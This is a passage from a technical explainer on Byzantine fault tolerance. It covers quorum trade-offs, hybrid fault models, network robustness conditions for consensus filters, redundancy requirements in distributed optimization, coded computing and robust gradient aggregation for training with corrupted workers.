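PBFT tolerates the same number of Byzantine members for safety as for liveness, but a designer can raise one number by lowering the other. Let f_safe be the most Byzantine members the group can contain without accepting conflicting results, and f_live the most it can contain and still produce results. The designer sets both by choosing the quorum size, q.

As in PBFT, safety requires any two quorums to share an honest member. Quorums of q members share at least 2q − n, so 2q − n must be greater than f_safe. For liveness, the honest members must be able to form a quorum while all the Byzantine ones stay silent, so q can be at most n − f_live. The largest overlap that liveness allows is therefore 2(n − f_live) − n, or n − 2f_live. This must be greater than f_safe, which gives

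n > 2f_live + f_safe.

With 100 members and a quorum of 67, any two quorums share at least 34 members, so the group stays safe with up to 33 liars and keeps working with up to 33 silent members. Raising the quorum to 80 raises the minimum overlap to 60, so the group stays safe with up to 59 liars, but 21 silent members can stop it. If 40 members were corrupted, the group would lose both guarantees with a quorum of 67. With a quorum of 80 it might halt, but it would never record two conflicting payments.

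The formula also accounts for several rows of the table. If the same f members may both lie and fall silent, n must exceed 3f. If members crash but never lie, f_safe can be zero, and n need only exceed 2f. Trusted counters have the same effect because a Byzantine member can still go silent but can't cast conflicting votes.

In *Optimal Flexible Consensus and its Application to Ethereum*, Neu, Sridhar and colleagues (2023) describe the formula as a classic impossibility result for partially synchronous networks, so a better voting scheme can't get round it. They argue that users who transfer large sums may reasonably prefer safety, because they may lose less from an interruption than from a double-spent payment. Operators can also restart a stalled system by removing the members that block it, whereas a single conflict breaks safety.

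Users of the same system may want different balances between withstanding liars and tolerating silent servers. In earlier designs, a cautious user could wait for more votes than the servers required, but the servers' smaller quorum still limited the benefit. If 100 servers use a quorum of 67 and the user waits for 90 votes, the two sets of voters share at least 57 members, enough to withstand 56 liars. Neu and colleagues add another round of votes, in which an honest server that has voted for one record never votes for a conflicting one. Two users who each wait for 90 of these votes must share at least 80 voters, so they can withstand 79 liars, but 11 silent servers can keep them waiting. On the Ethereum blockchain, the extra round added about 4.25 minutes to the average confirmation time between March and July 2023.

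Malkhi, Nayak and Ren (2019), in *Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, use the gap between f_safe and f_live differently. They assume that some corrupted servers try to break safety, for instance to spend money twice, but otherwise keep the service running because they earn fees from it. These "alive-but-corrupt" servers count towards f_safe but not f_live. In one example, a user tolerates 20% Byzantine servers and another 30% that are alive-but-corrupt, so half of the servers can be corrupt, although Byzantine servers alone still can't exceed a third.

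This depends on a guess about motives, and a competitor or a blackmailer might gain a lot from stopping the service. If the guess is wrong, only liveness suffers, because the safety calculation already treats these servers as fully Byzantine. *Orcaella* (2026) applies the idea to a faster protocol, whose users can accept results after two message delays or wait two delays longer to tolerate additional equivocators of this kind.

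### Mixed faults

A purely Byzantine design treats every fault as the worst possible one. In the synchronous Byzantine generals problem, a group of six computers therefore tolerates only one fault, the same as a group of four, even if the faulty computer has visibly crashed. Lincoln and Rushby (1993), in *A Formally Verified Algorithm for Interactive Consistency Under a Hybrid Fault Model*, find this counterintuitive, since a well-organised group of six can clearly survive more crashed computers than a group of four.

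In 1988, Thambidurai and Park proposed counting three kinds of fault separately. A member with an asymmetric fault sends different wrong values to different members, while one with a symmetric fault sends everyone the same wrong value. A member with a benign fault sends nothing, or something that every honest member can recognise as bad, such as a message that fails a format check. Under their condition, if the number of asymmetric faults is a, symmetric faults s, benign faults b and rounds of relaying m, then the number of members n must satisfy n > 2a + 2s + b + m, where m is at least a.

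When m equals a, each equivocator adds three to the right-hand side of that condition, each consistent liar adds two, and each visibly dead member adds one. Six computers can then tolerate one equivocator and two dead members, or one equivocator and one consistent liar. The figure of one for a dead member depends on messages arriving on time. Under partial synchrony, a silent member adds two, since the others can't tell whether it is dead.

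The original algorithm was wrong. It told members to record a visibly bad message as "error", pass that on, and leave errors out of the final vote. Lincoln and Rushby found a counterexample with five computers, in which the sender has a benign fault and one of the four receivers is Byzantine. The three honest receivers all record "error" and tell each other so. The Byzantine receiver sends each of them a different number. Each honest receiver discards its three errors and accepts the only number left, which came from the Byzantine receiver, so all three end up with different values. More receivers wouldn't have helped, because the mistake was in how the votes were counted.

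Thambidurai and Park had published a proof that the algorithm was correct. Lincoln and Rushby admit that they also "proved" an incorrect repair before developing a correct algorithm and checking its proof by computer. They concluded that informal proofs are too unreliable for systems where an error could be catastrophic.

A mixed design also fails if the designer misclassifies a fault. Six computers that can handle one equivocator and two dead members may not survive if one of the members counted as dead starts sending different plausible values to different peers. The cracked diode that stopped the shuttle countdown shows that ordinary hardware can fail this way.

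### Rounds, messages and fast decisions

Even when messages arrive on time, any deterministic procedure needs at least f + 1 rounds in the worst case, which is the number the generals' procedure takes. Dolev and Strong, in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, proved that this holds whatever information the members exchange, so signatures don't reduce the number. Dwork and colleagues note that it holds even if members can only crash. For example, a member may crash while sending a value, so that only one other member receives it, and that second member may crash the same way in the next round. A chain of f crashes can keep the value from most of the group for f rounds. With f + 1 rounds, at least one has no new crashes, and in that round everyone still running can share what they know. A group designed for 33 faults must therefore allow for 34 rounds, each long enough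 for the slowest message to arrive.

Dolev and Reischuk proved that the number of messages grows with the square of f: even with signatures, the honest members must sometimes send at least (1 + f/2)² messages. Their proof starts from the fact that a member who receives no messages must still choose an action. Suppose that at least half of the lieutenants would retreat if they received no messages, and that a loyal commander orders an attack. Let 1 + f/2 of those lieutenants be traitors who send each other nothing and each ignore the first f/2 messages they receive.

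Suppose one of these traitors receives at most f/2 messages from the loyal generals. The loyal generals couldn't distinguish this from a case in which he is a loyal lieutenant and the generals who wrote to him are traitors who send him nothing. That case would still have at most f traitors, but he would hear nothing and retreat while the others attack, so the procedure would fail. The loyal generals must therefore send each of the 1 + f/2 traitors at least 1 + f/2 messages.

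This comes to at least 289 messages for 100 members with f = 32, and at least 25,921 for 1,000 members with f = 320. Signatures help somewhat. Without them, Dolev and Reischuk's minimum is n(f + 1)/4, or 825 messages for the group of 100.

Their bound applied to broadcast, and for 40 years nobody knew whether weaker forms of agreement could use fewer messages. Civit and Gilbert (2023), in *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive*, report that every non-trivial form needs a number of messages on the order of f squared. Civit, Dzulfikar and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Consensus is Θ(n^2)*, presented a protocol for partially synchronous networks, where messages can arrive late. Its communication grows with the square of the group size, while that of the best earlier protocols grew with the cube.

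Faster decisions can also require more members. PBFT needs three message delays to reach a decision, while Paxos, a well-known protocol for crash faults, needs two. A Byzantine protocol can also decide in two under normal conditions, if the leader proposes a value and the members decide after one round of votes. This becomes difficult when the leader fails, because its replacement has to find out whether any member has already decided.

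A member that decides has seen n − f votes for a value, of which at least n − 2f are honest. The new leader can wait for only n − f reports and may miss f of those honest voters, which leaves n − 3f honest reports for the decided value and 2f reports that may support a rival. The decided value is certain to have more support only if n − 3f is greater than 2f, so this method needs 5f + 1 members.

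Martin and Alvisi claimed in 2006 that fast Byzantine consensus needs at least 5f + 1 members to tolerate f Byzantine ones. *Revisiting Optimal Resilience of Fast Byzantine Consensus* (2021) corrected a mistake in their proof and showed that the minimum is 5f − 1. The smaller group is enough because a new leader can sometimes identify the old leader as Byzantine. If two values both have votes from the same round, the old leader must have signed both proposals, which proves that it is Byzantine. The new leader can then ignore the old leader's report and wait for one from another member, knowing that at most f − 1 of the remaining members are Byzantine.

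The difference matters most in small groups. With f = 1, the minimum falls from six members to four, the same as for PBFT. For larger f, a designer can use fewer members by requiring two-delay decisions only when at most t members are actually faulty, which takes 3f + 2t − 1 members. With t = 1 this is 3f + 1, so a group of PBFT's size can decide in two delays if at most one member is faulty.

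## How many connections does each member need?

The one-third limit assumes that every member can send messages directly to every other. Robots with short-range radios, or sensors spread over a large site, often can't, so they rely on their neighbours to pass messages on. A Byzantine neighbour can alter or withhold those messages. A group with plenty of honest members may fail because too few of them can communicate directly.

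### Separate paths

*The Byzantine generals strike again* (Dolev, 1982) proved that agreement is possible if and only if the Byzantine members are fewer than a third of the group and fewer than half the network's connectivity. Connectivity is the smallest number of members whose removal would split the network into parts that can't reach each other. (If everyone is linked to everyone, it is one less than the number of members by convention.) To tolerate f Byzantine members, a group therefore needs at least 3f + 1 members and a network that stays connected whichever 2f of them are removed. *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment* (Dolev, 1981) had found that the same two conditions apply even if the members don't know the network's layout.

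Suppose that A can hear from Z only through 2f other members. If f of them report that Z's value is 0 and the other f report 100, either half could be lying, and A can't tell which. A network that meets Dolev's condition has at least 2f + 1 paths between any two members that aren't direct neighbours. Because these paths share no intermediate members, at most f of them contain a liar, so the true message arrives over at least f + 1. With signatures, f + 1 paths are enough, because a liar can withhold a signed message but can't alter it.

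A ring fails this test at any size. Suppose A, B, C and D form a ring in that order. Four members can withstand one liar if they can all talk to each other directly, but here A hears about C only through B and D. If B reports that C's value is 0 and D reports 100, A cannot tell who is lying. A ring of a thousand still has only two paths between A and the member opposite, so it cannot guarantee agreement with even one Byzantine member.

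In a star, every member is linked only to a central hub. A corrupt hub can send each member a different message, or go silent and leave the members unable to communicate. The number of corrupt members a star is guaranteed to survive is therefore again zero, although it can do well if the hub is honest. With 99 members around it, an honest hub could collect their values and send back the median, which 49 liars among them could not push outside the range of the honest members' values.

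### Filtering and averaging

Procedures that relay messages along many paths tend to need a lot of computation, according to *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013). Members can use a much simpler procedure if they only need approximate agreement, in which the honest members' values move ever closer together and stay within their starting range. In this procedure, each member looks only at its neighbours' latest values.

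Simply averaging those values isn't safe, because one member that never changes its value can eventually pull everyone else to it. Members therefore discard extreme values first, using a mean-subsequence-reduced (MSR) filter. In the version that Vaidya, Tseng and Liang (2012) analysed in *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs*, each honest member repeats four steps:

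1. Send its current value to its neighbours.
2. Collect the values they send.
3. Discard the f highest and the f lowest.
4. Average the rest with its own value, and adopt the result.

A false value can survive the filter only if it lies between two honest ones. If it were higher than every honest value, for example, it would be among the f highest and the member would discard it.

Suppose seven drones, A to G, must agree on an altitude, and each can hear all the others. A to F are honest and start at 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 metres. G is corrupted and always sends 0 to A, B and C and 100 to D, E and F. The drones use f = 1. In the first round, A receives 12, 14, 16, 18, 20 and 0. It discards 0 and 20, averages the other four with its own 10, and moves to 14. D receives 10, 12, 14, 18, 20 and 100, discards 10 and 100, and stays at 16.

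| Round | A, B and C (metres) | D, E and F (metres) | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10, 12, 14 | 16, 18, 20 | 10 |
| 1 | 14 each | 16 each | 2 |
| 2 | 14.8 each | 15.2 each | 0.4 |
| 3 | 14.96 each | 15.04 each | 0.08 |

The gap shrinks to a fifth of its size each round. G still has some influence over where the drones end up. If it sent 0 to everyone, they would settle at 14 metres, whereas the honest average is 15.

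### When the filter discards too much

With f = 1, a member of a ring receives two values and discards both, so its own value never changes, even if everyone is honest. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) describes the same failure in groups of robots that have too few neighbours. Vaidya and colleagues prove that each member needs at least 2f + 1 incoming links.

Even that isn't always enough. LeBlanc and colleagues describe a network of eight members in two groups of four. Each member is linked to the other three in its own group and to two in the other. The connectivity is five, so by Dolev's conditions the network can support agreement despite two Byzantine members. But suppose one group starts at 10, the other starts at 20, and everyone uses the filter with f = 2. A member at 10 receives three 10s and two 20s, and discards both 20s as extreme. Members at 20 likewise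 discard the 10s. Neither group ever changes its value, so the two never agree, even though no member is Byzantine.

Vaidya and colleagues found the same problem in a cube whose eight corners are members and whose edges are links. If the top four corners hold one value and the bottom four another, each member has only one neighbour with a different value, and with f = 1 it discards that value. Higher-dimensional cubes have more links per member, but each member still has only one link to the opposite half. A ten-dimensional cube has 1,024 members and a connectivity of ten, which is enough for a relaying procedure to withstand four Byzantine members, but the filter can't guarantee agreement even for f = 1.

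LeBlanc and colleagues prove that the filter keeps the honest members' values within their starting range on any network, as long as no member hears from more than f liars. On a poorly connected network, however, those values may not converge.

### Robust networks

In the network of eight, each member needed a third neighbour in the other group, because the filter can discard up to f values on one side and at least one has to get through. LeBlanc and colleagues turn this into a general property. A network is r-robust if, for any two groups of members that don't overlap, at least one group contains a member with r or more neighbours outside its own group. In symbols, let V be the set of all members and N_i the set of neighbours that member i hears from. The network is r-robust if, for all nonempty subsets S₁ and S₂ of V that share no member,

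|N_i \ S_k| ≥ r for some member i of S_k, where k is 1 or 2.

The two groups represent members with high values and members with low ones. If an honest member of either group hears from enough members outside it, its value will move towards theirs. The network of eight is only 2-robust, but with f = 2 it would need to be at least 3-robust even if nobody lied.

When some members lie, honest members need enough links to other honest members. Vaidya and colleagues found the exact condition for a network with up to f Byzantine members, wherever they are. After any set F of at most f members is removed, for any two separate groups L and R among the rest, at least one group must contain a member with f + 1 or more incoming links from remaining members outside that group. This means the network must still be (f + 1)-robust after losing any f members.

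The proof that this condition is necessary applies to every rule that uses only current values and keeps honest members within the honest range. Suppose the condition fails, and members of L start at 10 and members of R at 20. The liars in F tell L's members 0 and R's members 30. A member of L may then hear 0 from up to f neighbours, values above 10 from up to f others, and 10 from the rest. It mustn't go below 10 if the low reports are false, or above 10 if the high ones are. It can't tell which are false, so it has to stay at 10, and members of R have to stay at 20 for the same reason.

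These results assume that messages arrive on time. Vaidya and colleagues state that if delays have no limit, each member needs at least 3f + 1 incoming links and the group must have more than 5f members.

### What liars can do, and where they are

LeBlanc and colleagues distinguish "malicious" members, which may lie but send the same value to all their neighbours, from "Byzantine" members, which can also send different values to different neighbours. The weaker, malicious kind is realistic when members communicate by open radio broadcast or observe each other directly.

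The three heaters show the difference when they use LeBlanc and colleagues' version of the filter, which discards a value only if it is more extreme than the member's own. A is at 20.1 degrees, B is at 20.3 and C is the liar. If C has to send the same value to both, such as 100, A discards it, keeps B's value and moves to 20.2. B discards both values it receives and stays at 20.3, while A keeps moving closer to B. But if C can send 0 to A and 100 to B, each honest member receives one value above its own and one below. Both members discard both values, so they stay 0.2 degrees apart.

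According to Lee and Panagou's *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025), this filter can withstand at most n/2, rounded up, minus one broadcast-only liars in a group of n members. For 100 members that is 49, compared with 33 if liars can equivocate.

A designer can also limit the number of liars in each member's neighbourhood instead of in the whole group. Suppose 1,000 robots form a line in which the first five are all linked to each other and each later robot is linked to the three before it. This network is 3-robust, because a complete group of five is 3-robust and adding a member with three links keeps it so. If every seventh robot is a liar, there are 142 liars, but no honest robot receives values from more than one, so the filter with f = 1 still works. Two liars next to each other can defeat it by sending the same extreme value to a neighbour they share, which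 discards only one copy.

The table gives the conditions that LeBlanc and colleagues and Vaidya and colleagues found for networks that don't change.

| Kind of liar | At most f in the whole group | At most f among any honest member's neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Sends everyone the same value | (f + 1, f + 1)-robust: necessary and sufficient | (2f + 1)-robust: sufficient |
| Can equivocate | (f + 1)-robust after losing any f members: necessary and sufficient | (2f + 1)-robust: sufficient |

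The condition with two numbers deals with the possibility that only the liars have enough outside neighbours. For any two separate groups, it requires either that every member of one group has at least f + 1 neighbours outside that group, or that at least f + 1 members of the two groups combined have that many neighbours outside their own group. Since there are at most f liars, at least one of those f + 1 members is honest.

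The (2f + 1) condition works because a member that hears 2f + 1 outsiders hears at least f + 1 honest ones. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (2022) adds that some 2f-robust networks fail, but a network that isn't (2f + 1)-robust may succeed. A complete group of 100 is 50-robust, so this condition guarantees only that it can tolerate 24 equivocating liars. The exact condition gives 33, because the 67 members left after removing any 33 are still 34-robust.

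### What more links buy

A network can meet the exact condition without linking every pair of members. Vaidya and colleagues describe a "core network", in which 2f + 1 members are all linked to each other and every other member is linked to all of them. This network has (2f + 1)(n − f − 1) links. The table compares this design with others for 100 members, assuming that liars can equivocate.

| Network of 100 members | Links | Byzantine members it is guaranteed to tolerate |
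|---|---|---|
| Star | 99 | 0 |
| Ring | 100 | 0 |
| Core network for f = 1 | 294 | 1 |
| Core network for f = 10 | 1,869 | 10 |
| Core network for f = 33 | 4,422 | 33 |
| Complete | 4,950 | 33 |

A core network needs far fewer links than a complete one when f is small, but almost as many when f is close to the one-third limit. Lee and Panagou calculated the minimum number of links a network needs to be as robust as possible for its size. For a 50-robust network of 100 members, their formula gives 3,701 links, about three-quarters of the number in a complete network.

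Fewer links can also slow agreement. If the seven drones form a core network with C, D and the liar G at its centre, they have 15 links instead of 21. With the same starting altitudes and the same lies, the gap after three rounds is 2.6 metres instead of 8 centimetres. Each outer drone receives only three values and keeps one, so it gets less information in each round.

Robustness is hard to verify in a large network. Lee and Panagou note that determining it is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Anand and Pappas could check a small network of language-model agents by trying every way of dividing it. For larger groups, it is easier to build a robust network by giving each new member enough links, as with the line of robots.

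Each link also adds messages to every round. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) applies r-robustness to language-model agents and points out that the extra messages raise the cost of running the models. Linking all 1,000 robots in the line to each other would take 499,500 links instead of 2,995.

More links let each member hear from more honest members, but they also let each liar spread a false belief to more members. In the complete network, every honest robot would hear all 142 liars, and a filter that discards only one value from each end would no longer protect it. With f raised to 333, the largest number the one-third limit allows, the robots could withstand that many liars in any positions. In the original line, one extra link can do harm if the filter stays the same. Robot 10 already hears the liar at position 7, and a link to the liar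 at position 14 would let the two liars push robot 10 outside the honest range.

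## How much of what members know must be duplicated?

The sensors in three separate rooms could not correct a false reading from C, because no other sensor measured C's room. Theorists have worked out exactly how much members' information must overlap for the group to correct such errors.

To study duplication separately from agreement, researchers usually assume a trusted server that collects the reports and works out the answer, like the shared display in the three-sensor example. Members report only to the server, so a liar can't tell different peers different things. The one-third limit therefore doesn't apply, though the liars must still be a minority.

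### The condition

Gupta and Vaidya (2020), in *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization*, consider a group in which each member has a cost function, which assigns a cost to every possible answer. When robots choose a meeting place, for example, each robot's cost might be the distance it has to travel, while a sensor's cost might be how badly an answer fits its reading. Liars may never reveal their true costs, so the server looks for the answer that minimizes the total cost for only the honest members.

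Gupta and Vaidya proved that the server can always find this answer exactly if and only if the costs have 2f-redundancy, which means that any n − 2f honest members lead to the same answer as all the honest members together. Let Q_i(x) be member i's cost for the answer x. For every set S of n − f members, and every set T of at least n − 2f members within S, 2f-redundancy requires

arg min Σ_{i∈T} Q_i(x) = arg min Σ_{i∈S} Q_i(x),

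where "arg min" stands for the answer, or the tied answers, with the lowest total cost.

The number is 2f rather than f because the f liars withhold their own information and can also make f honest members look like the liars.

The proof uses two situations in which the server receives identical reports. Suppose the condition fails, so that some n − 2f honest members have information that fits two different answers, x and y. Of the remaining 2f members, f report information that fits only x, and the other f report information that fits only y. The right answer is x if the second f are lying and y if the first f are lying. The server must give the same answer in both situations, so it is wrong in one of them.

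When 2f-redundancy holds, the server can search for an answer and a set of n − f members such that any n − 2f members of the set would give that answer on their own. A set of honest members always passes this test, so the search succeeds. Any set that passes contains at least n − 2f honest members, and 2f-redundancy guarantees that their answer is right. But the search is very slow. With 30 members, ten of them liars, there are about 30 million sets of 20 to consider, and each contains 184,756 sets of ten.

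### One equation per sensor

Suppose that each sensor supplies one linear equation in d unknowns. Finding d unknowns takes at least d equations, and under 2f-redundancy any n − 2f of the equations must be enough. This gives

n ≥ d + 2f.

For example, three sensors measure two numbers, x and y, whose true values are 3 and 1. A reports that x = 3 and B reports that y = 1. C falsely reports that x + y = 7. A and B give (3, 1), A and C give (3, 4), and B and C give (6, 1). Each answer fits two of the three reports, so the server can't tell which report is false.

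A fourth sensor, D, now reports that x − y = 2. The reports from A, B and D all fit (3, 1), and no other answer fits three reports. C could not have prevented this with a different lie. To fit three reports, a false answer would have to fit at least two honest ones, and any two honest reports here have only the true answer in common.

Tolerating each additional sensor that sends false data requires two more equations, while tolerating a silent sensor requires only one, because the server can identify which equation is missing. The table shows what 30 sensors can tolerate if any d of their equations are enough to find the d unknowns.

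| Unknowns (d) | Spare equations (30 − d) | Silent sensors tolerated | Liars tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 29 | 14 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 28 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The spare equations have to cover every unknown well enough. If 28 of the 30 sensors measure x and only two measure y, the formula would allow 14 liars, but a single liar among the two that measure y makes y impossible to determine. Gupta and Vaidya note that Chong and colleagues and Pajic and colleagues found a condition of this kind in 2015 for sensors that each observe part of a system. The system's whole state can be recovered despite f faulty sensors if and only if any n − 2f sensors are enough to determine it.

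Without a trusted server, the members also need to agree on what each of them reported. If f is less than n/3 and all members can communicate directly, they can use a Byzantine broadcast procedure to agree, and each can then do the server's calculation. Thirty such sensors with ten unknowns could therefore tolerate nine corrupted sensors instead of ten.

Gupta, Doan and Vaidya (2020), in *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy*, give a faster method for groups without a server, but they can guarantee it only against fewer liars. Each member keeps an estimate of the answer. In every round it discards the f estimates farthest from its own, moves towards the rest, and then moves to the nearest answer that fits its own information perfectly. Given 2f-redundancy, this finds the exact answer if

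f/(n − f) < (√(1 + λ/μ) − 1)².

Here λ measures how sharply the honest members' average cost rises away from the best answer, and μ limits how sharply any one member's cost can curve. The ratio λ/μ is at most 1, so the guarantee never holds when more than about 15% of the group is corrupted. If each sensor supplies one equation in two unknowns, the ratio is at most a half. The method then needs at least 21 members to guarantee success against one liar, although four members have enough information to find the answer.

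### Noisy information

Real measurements contain errors, so different sets of honest sensors give slightly different answers and exact 2f-redundancy fails. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, replaced it with (2f, ε)-redundancy, which requires that dropping up to f members from any group of n − f changes the answer by at most a distance ε.

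They proved that a server can guarantee an error of at most ε only if the group has (2f, ε)-redundancy. Suppose that n − f honest members together give the answer 10, but n − 2f of them would give 11 on their own. Liars can choose reports that, combined with those of the n − 2f members, give 12. The reports are then consistent with an honest answer of either 10 or 12. Any answer the server chooses is at least 1 away from one of these, so it can't guarantee an error below 1.

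If the group has (2f, ε)-redundancy, the server can keep the error within 2ε. For each set of n − f members, it calculates how far the answer could move if f of them were left out, and it chooses the set whose answer could move least. The answer from that set is within ε of the answer from some n − 2f honest members, which is within ε of the full honest answer. This leaves a factor-of-two gap between what Liu and colleagues proved necessary and what they achieved.

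The search is again too slow for large groups, so they also tested two simple filters in a simulation where six members, one of them a liar, estimated two unknowns. The group had (2f, ε)-redundancy with ε = 0.089. Both filters ended within 0.024 of the honest members' answer, whether the liar reversed its reports or sent random ones. Measurement noise had already put the honest members' answer 0.08 away from the true values, so it caused more error than the liar did.

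One of the two filters discards the f largest reports. Liu and colleagues' proof guarantees that it works in this case only if at most 15% of agents lie. It still worked when one in six (17%) lied, but only against two kinds of lie, neither designed to defeat it.

### Sharing protection between tasks

The amount of overlap among sensors depends on what they can observe. When a server hands out computing work, the designer can create overlap deliberately, most simply by giving the same task to several workers and taking the majority result.

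Suppose 30 workers handle ten tasks, with three workers on each task and a majority vote deciding each answer. A single liar on a task is always outvoted, but two can win the vote, so the group is guaranteed to survive only one liar among the 30. It could survive as many as ten if each had a different task. If two random workers are corrupt, the chance that they share a task is 2 in 29, or about 7%, but an adversary who knows the assignments will choose two who do.

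*Lagrange Coded Computing* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2018) spreads the protection over all the tasks. The server gives each worker a mixture of the inputs instead of a copy. Suppose the two tasks are to multiply 4 by 3 and 6 by 3. The server draws a straight line whose height is 4 at position 1 and 6 at position 2, so its height is 8 at position 3 and 10 at position 4. It then gives each of four workers one of these heights to multiply by 3.

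The correct results are 12, 18, 24 and 30, which also lie on a straight line. If the third worker reports 50, the other three results still line up, and no other line passes through three of the four. The server discards the 50 and takes 12 and 18 as the answers to the two tasks. It needs four workers to tolerate one liar, while replication would need six.

If the task were to square each number, the results would lie on a parabola. It takes three points to fix a parabola and two to fix a line, so the server would need a fifth worker. In general, the method works for polynomials, which are calculations made up of additions and multiplications. The degree, D, is the largest number of inputs multiplied together in any term. With N workers and K tasks, the method tolerates s silent workers and f liars if

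(K − 1)D + 1 + s + 2f ≤ N.

The first two terms give the number of points needed to determine the curve. Each silent worker then requires one extra worker and each liar requires two, as in the sensor example. The formula here omits Yu and colleagues' term for keeping the data secret from workers who collude. The table applies the formula to the 30 workers and ten tasks.

| Method | Silent workers tolerated, if nobody lies | Liars tolerated, if nobody is silent |
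|---|---|---|
| Three copies of each task | 2 | 1 |
| Coding, degree 1 | 20 | 10 |
| Coding, degree 2 | 11 | 5 |
| Coding, degree 3 | 2 | 1 |

Each worker does one task's worth of calculation in every row. At degree 1, coding tolerates ten times as many liars as replication. At degree 3 it has no advantage, and at higher degrees this form of coding needs more than 30 workers.

Multiplying a matrix by a fixed vector has degree 1. Multiplying pairs of matrices has degree 2, as does finding the direction in which to adjust a linear model fitted by least squares. Many other jobs, such as summarizing a document or checking a computer program, have no usable low-degree formula, so of the two methods only replication works for them. Yu and colleagues proved that for calculations that are linear in each input, such as multiplying matrices, no scheme that mixes the data linearly can tolerate more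 liars.

Gupta and Vaidya point out the connection with error-correcting codes, which protect stored or transmitted data. A code can correct f wrong symbols if and only if any two valid messages differ in at least 2f + 1 places. Here too, if two valid messages differed in only 2f places, f errors could bring one halfway to the other.

When the number of liars exceeds the limit, coding can produce more wrong answers than replication. With ten tasks of degree 1, eleven liars can report points on a false curve that also passes through nine honest workers' results. The false curve then fits 20 results, while the true one fits only the 19 honest ones, so all ten tasks can get wrong answers. Under replication, eleven liars can win the vote on at most five tasks.

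### Training a model with corrupted workers

Coding requires a server that holds all the data, but in many machine-learning systems, workers keep their own data and the server has to rely on what they report.

Training proceeds in rounds. The server sends every worker the current model, which is a long list of numbers. Each worker uses its own data to calculate a gradient, a list of the same length that gives the direction in which the model's error increases fastest. The server averages the gradients and moves the model a small step in the opposite direction. A single corrupted worker can move that average anywhere, so designers replace it with a more robust rule. Three common ones are:

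- the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each number in the list separately;
- the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, which drops the f highest and f lowest values of each number and averages the rest, much like the MSR filter;
- Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced in 2017, and which selects the one gradient that lies closest to its neighbours. For each gradient it adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest others, then chooses the gradient with the smallest total.

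Suppose the gradient is a single number, f is 1, and five workers send 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and −100. The plain average is −19.06, while all three robust rules give 1.1. The four honest workers average 1.175, so the robust result is slightly off but still moves the model in the right direction.

These rules work best when the workers have similar data. Liu and colleagues note that 2f-redundancy holds if every worker's data come from the same distribution, because the same model would then be best for any large enough group of honest workers. With finite data, some random noise remains, which can make a corrupted worker's false reports hard to detect.

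### When honest workers look like liars

Now suppose all five workers are honest, but the last one has different data and sends 10 instead of −100. The true average is 2.94. The median gives 1.2, the trimmed mean about 1.23 and Krum 1.1, so all three rules nearly ignore the fifth worker. To the server, an honest worker with unusual data looks like a corrupted one. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) describes this as the basic difficulty of the problem.

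Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, calculated how much protection this costs. They measure how far the honest gradients g_i differ from their average g with two numbers, G and B, such that for every possible model

average of ‖g_i − g‖² over the honest workers ≤ G² + B²‖g‖².

At the best model for the honest workers as a whole, the average gradient g is zero, so G measures the disagreement that remains at that point. B measures how much the disagreement can grow as g gets larger.

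They proved that no algorithm can guarantee a useful result unless

f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

Even below this breakdown point, the worst-case error can't be less than

(1/8μ) × G² × f/(n − (2 + B²)f),

where the error is how much worse the final model performs on the honest workers' data than the best possible model, and μ measures how sharply performance worsens away from the best model. More rounds of training can't remove this error. The table shows both limits for 100 workers.

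| B² | Breakdown point | Most liars among 100 | f/(n − (2 + B²)f) with nine liars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 33% | 33 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 25% | 24 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 10% | 9 | 0.90 |

(The 33% in the second row has nothing to do with the one-third limit on agreement. The server here is trusted, and the figure depends entirely on the data.)

The proof again uses two situations that the server can't tell apart. One group of f workers strongly favours one model, another group of f strongly favours a second model, and the remaining n − 2f slightly favour the second. Either group of f could be the liars, and every model performs badly in at least one of the situations. Above the breakdown point, the remaining workers can be almost indifferent and the two favoured models can be any distance apart, so the error has no limit.

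Allouah and colleagues also trained a simple model to recognise handwritten digits, with ten honest workers that each had examples of only one digit. The corrupted workers reversed their gradients. The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and a fourth rule all failed once more than a quarter of the workers were corrupt, even though the server first blended each gradient with the ones most similar to it. The older theory, which put the breakdown point at one half, could not explain this. The experiment included only one attack, so a more effective one might succeed with fewer corrupt workers.

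### How much a better rule can help

Allouah and colleagues' breakdown point holds for every algorithm, but a poor aggregation rule can fail at a smaller corrupted fraction. Researchers compare rules by a number κ. The squared distance between a rule's output and the honest average is at most κ times the average squared distance of the honest gradients from that average. Training with such a rule is sure to work if κB² is less than 1. The smallest possible κ is f/(n − 2f), which turns this condition into f/n < 1/(2 + B²), the same breakdown point. Allouah and colleagues knew of no rule that reaches this κ exactly, but blending similar gradients before aggregating brings several rules within a constant factor of it.

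*Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) extends the analysis to workers that estimate each gradient from a small random sample of their data, as is usual. The sampling adds noise, and robust rules turn part of this noise into a lasting error. Workers can remove that part by sending a running average of their recent gradients, known as momentum, because random errors cancel out over time. Averaging does not remove the error caused by differences between the workers' data, which is proportional to κG²/(1 − κB²). Ruan and colleagues proved that some rules with a given κ do no better than this, though others with the same κ might.

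Their experiments with 17 workers fit this account. With no corrupt workers, momentum brought the robust rules close to the performance of plain averaging when the workers had similar data but noisy gradients. When the workers had very different data, the robust rules did noticeably worse than plain averaging, with or without momentum, so protection can reduce performance even when nobody attacks the system. With four corrupted workers, momentum reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

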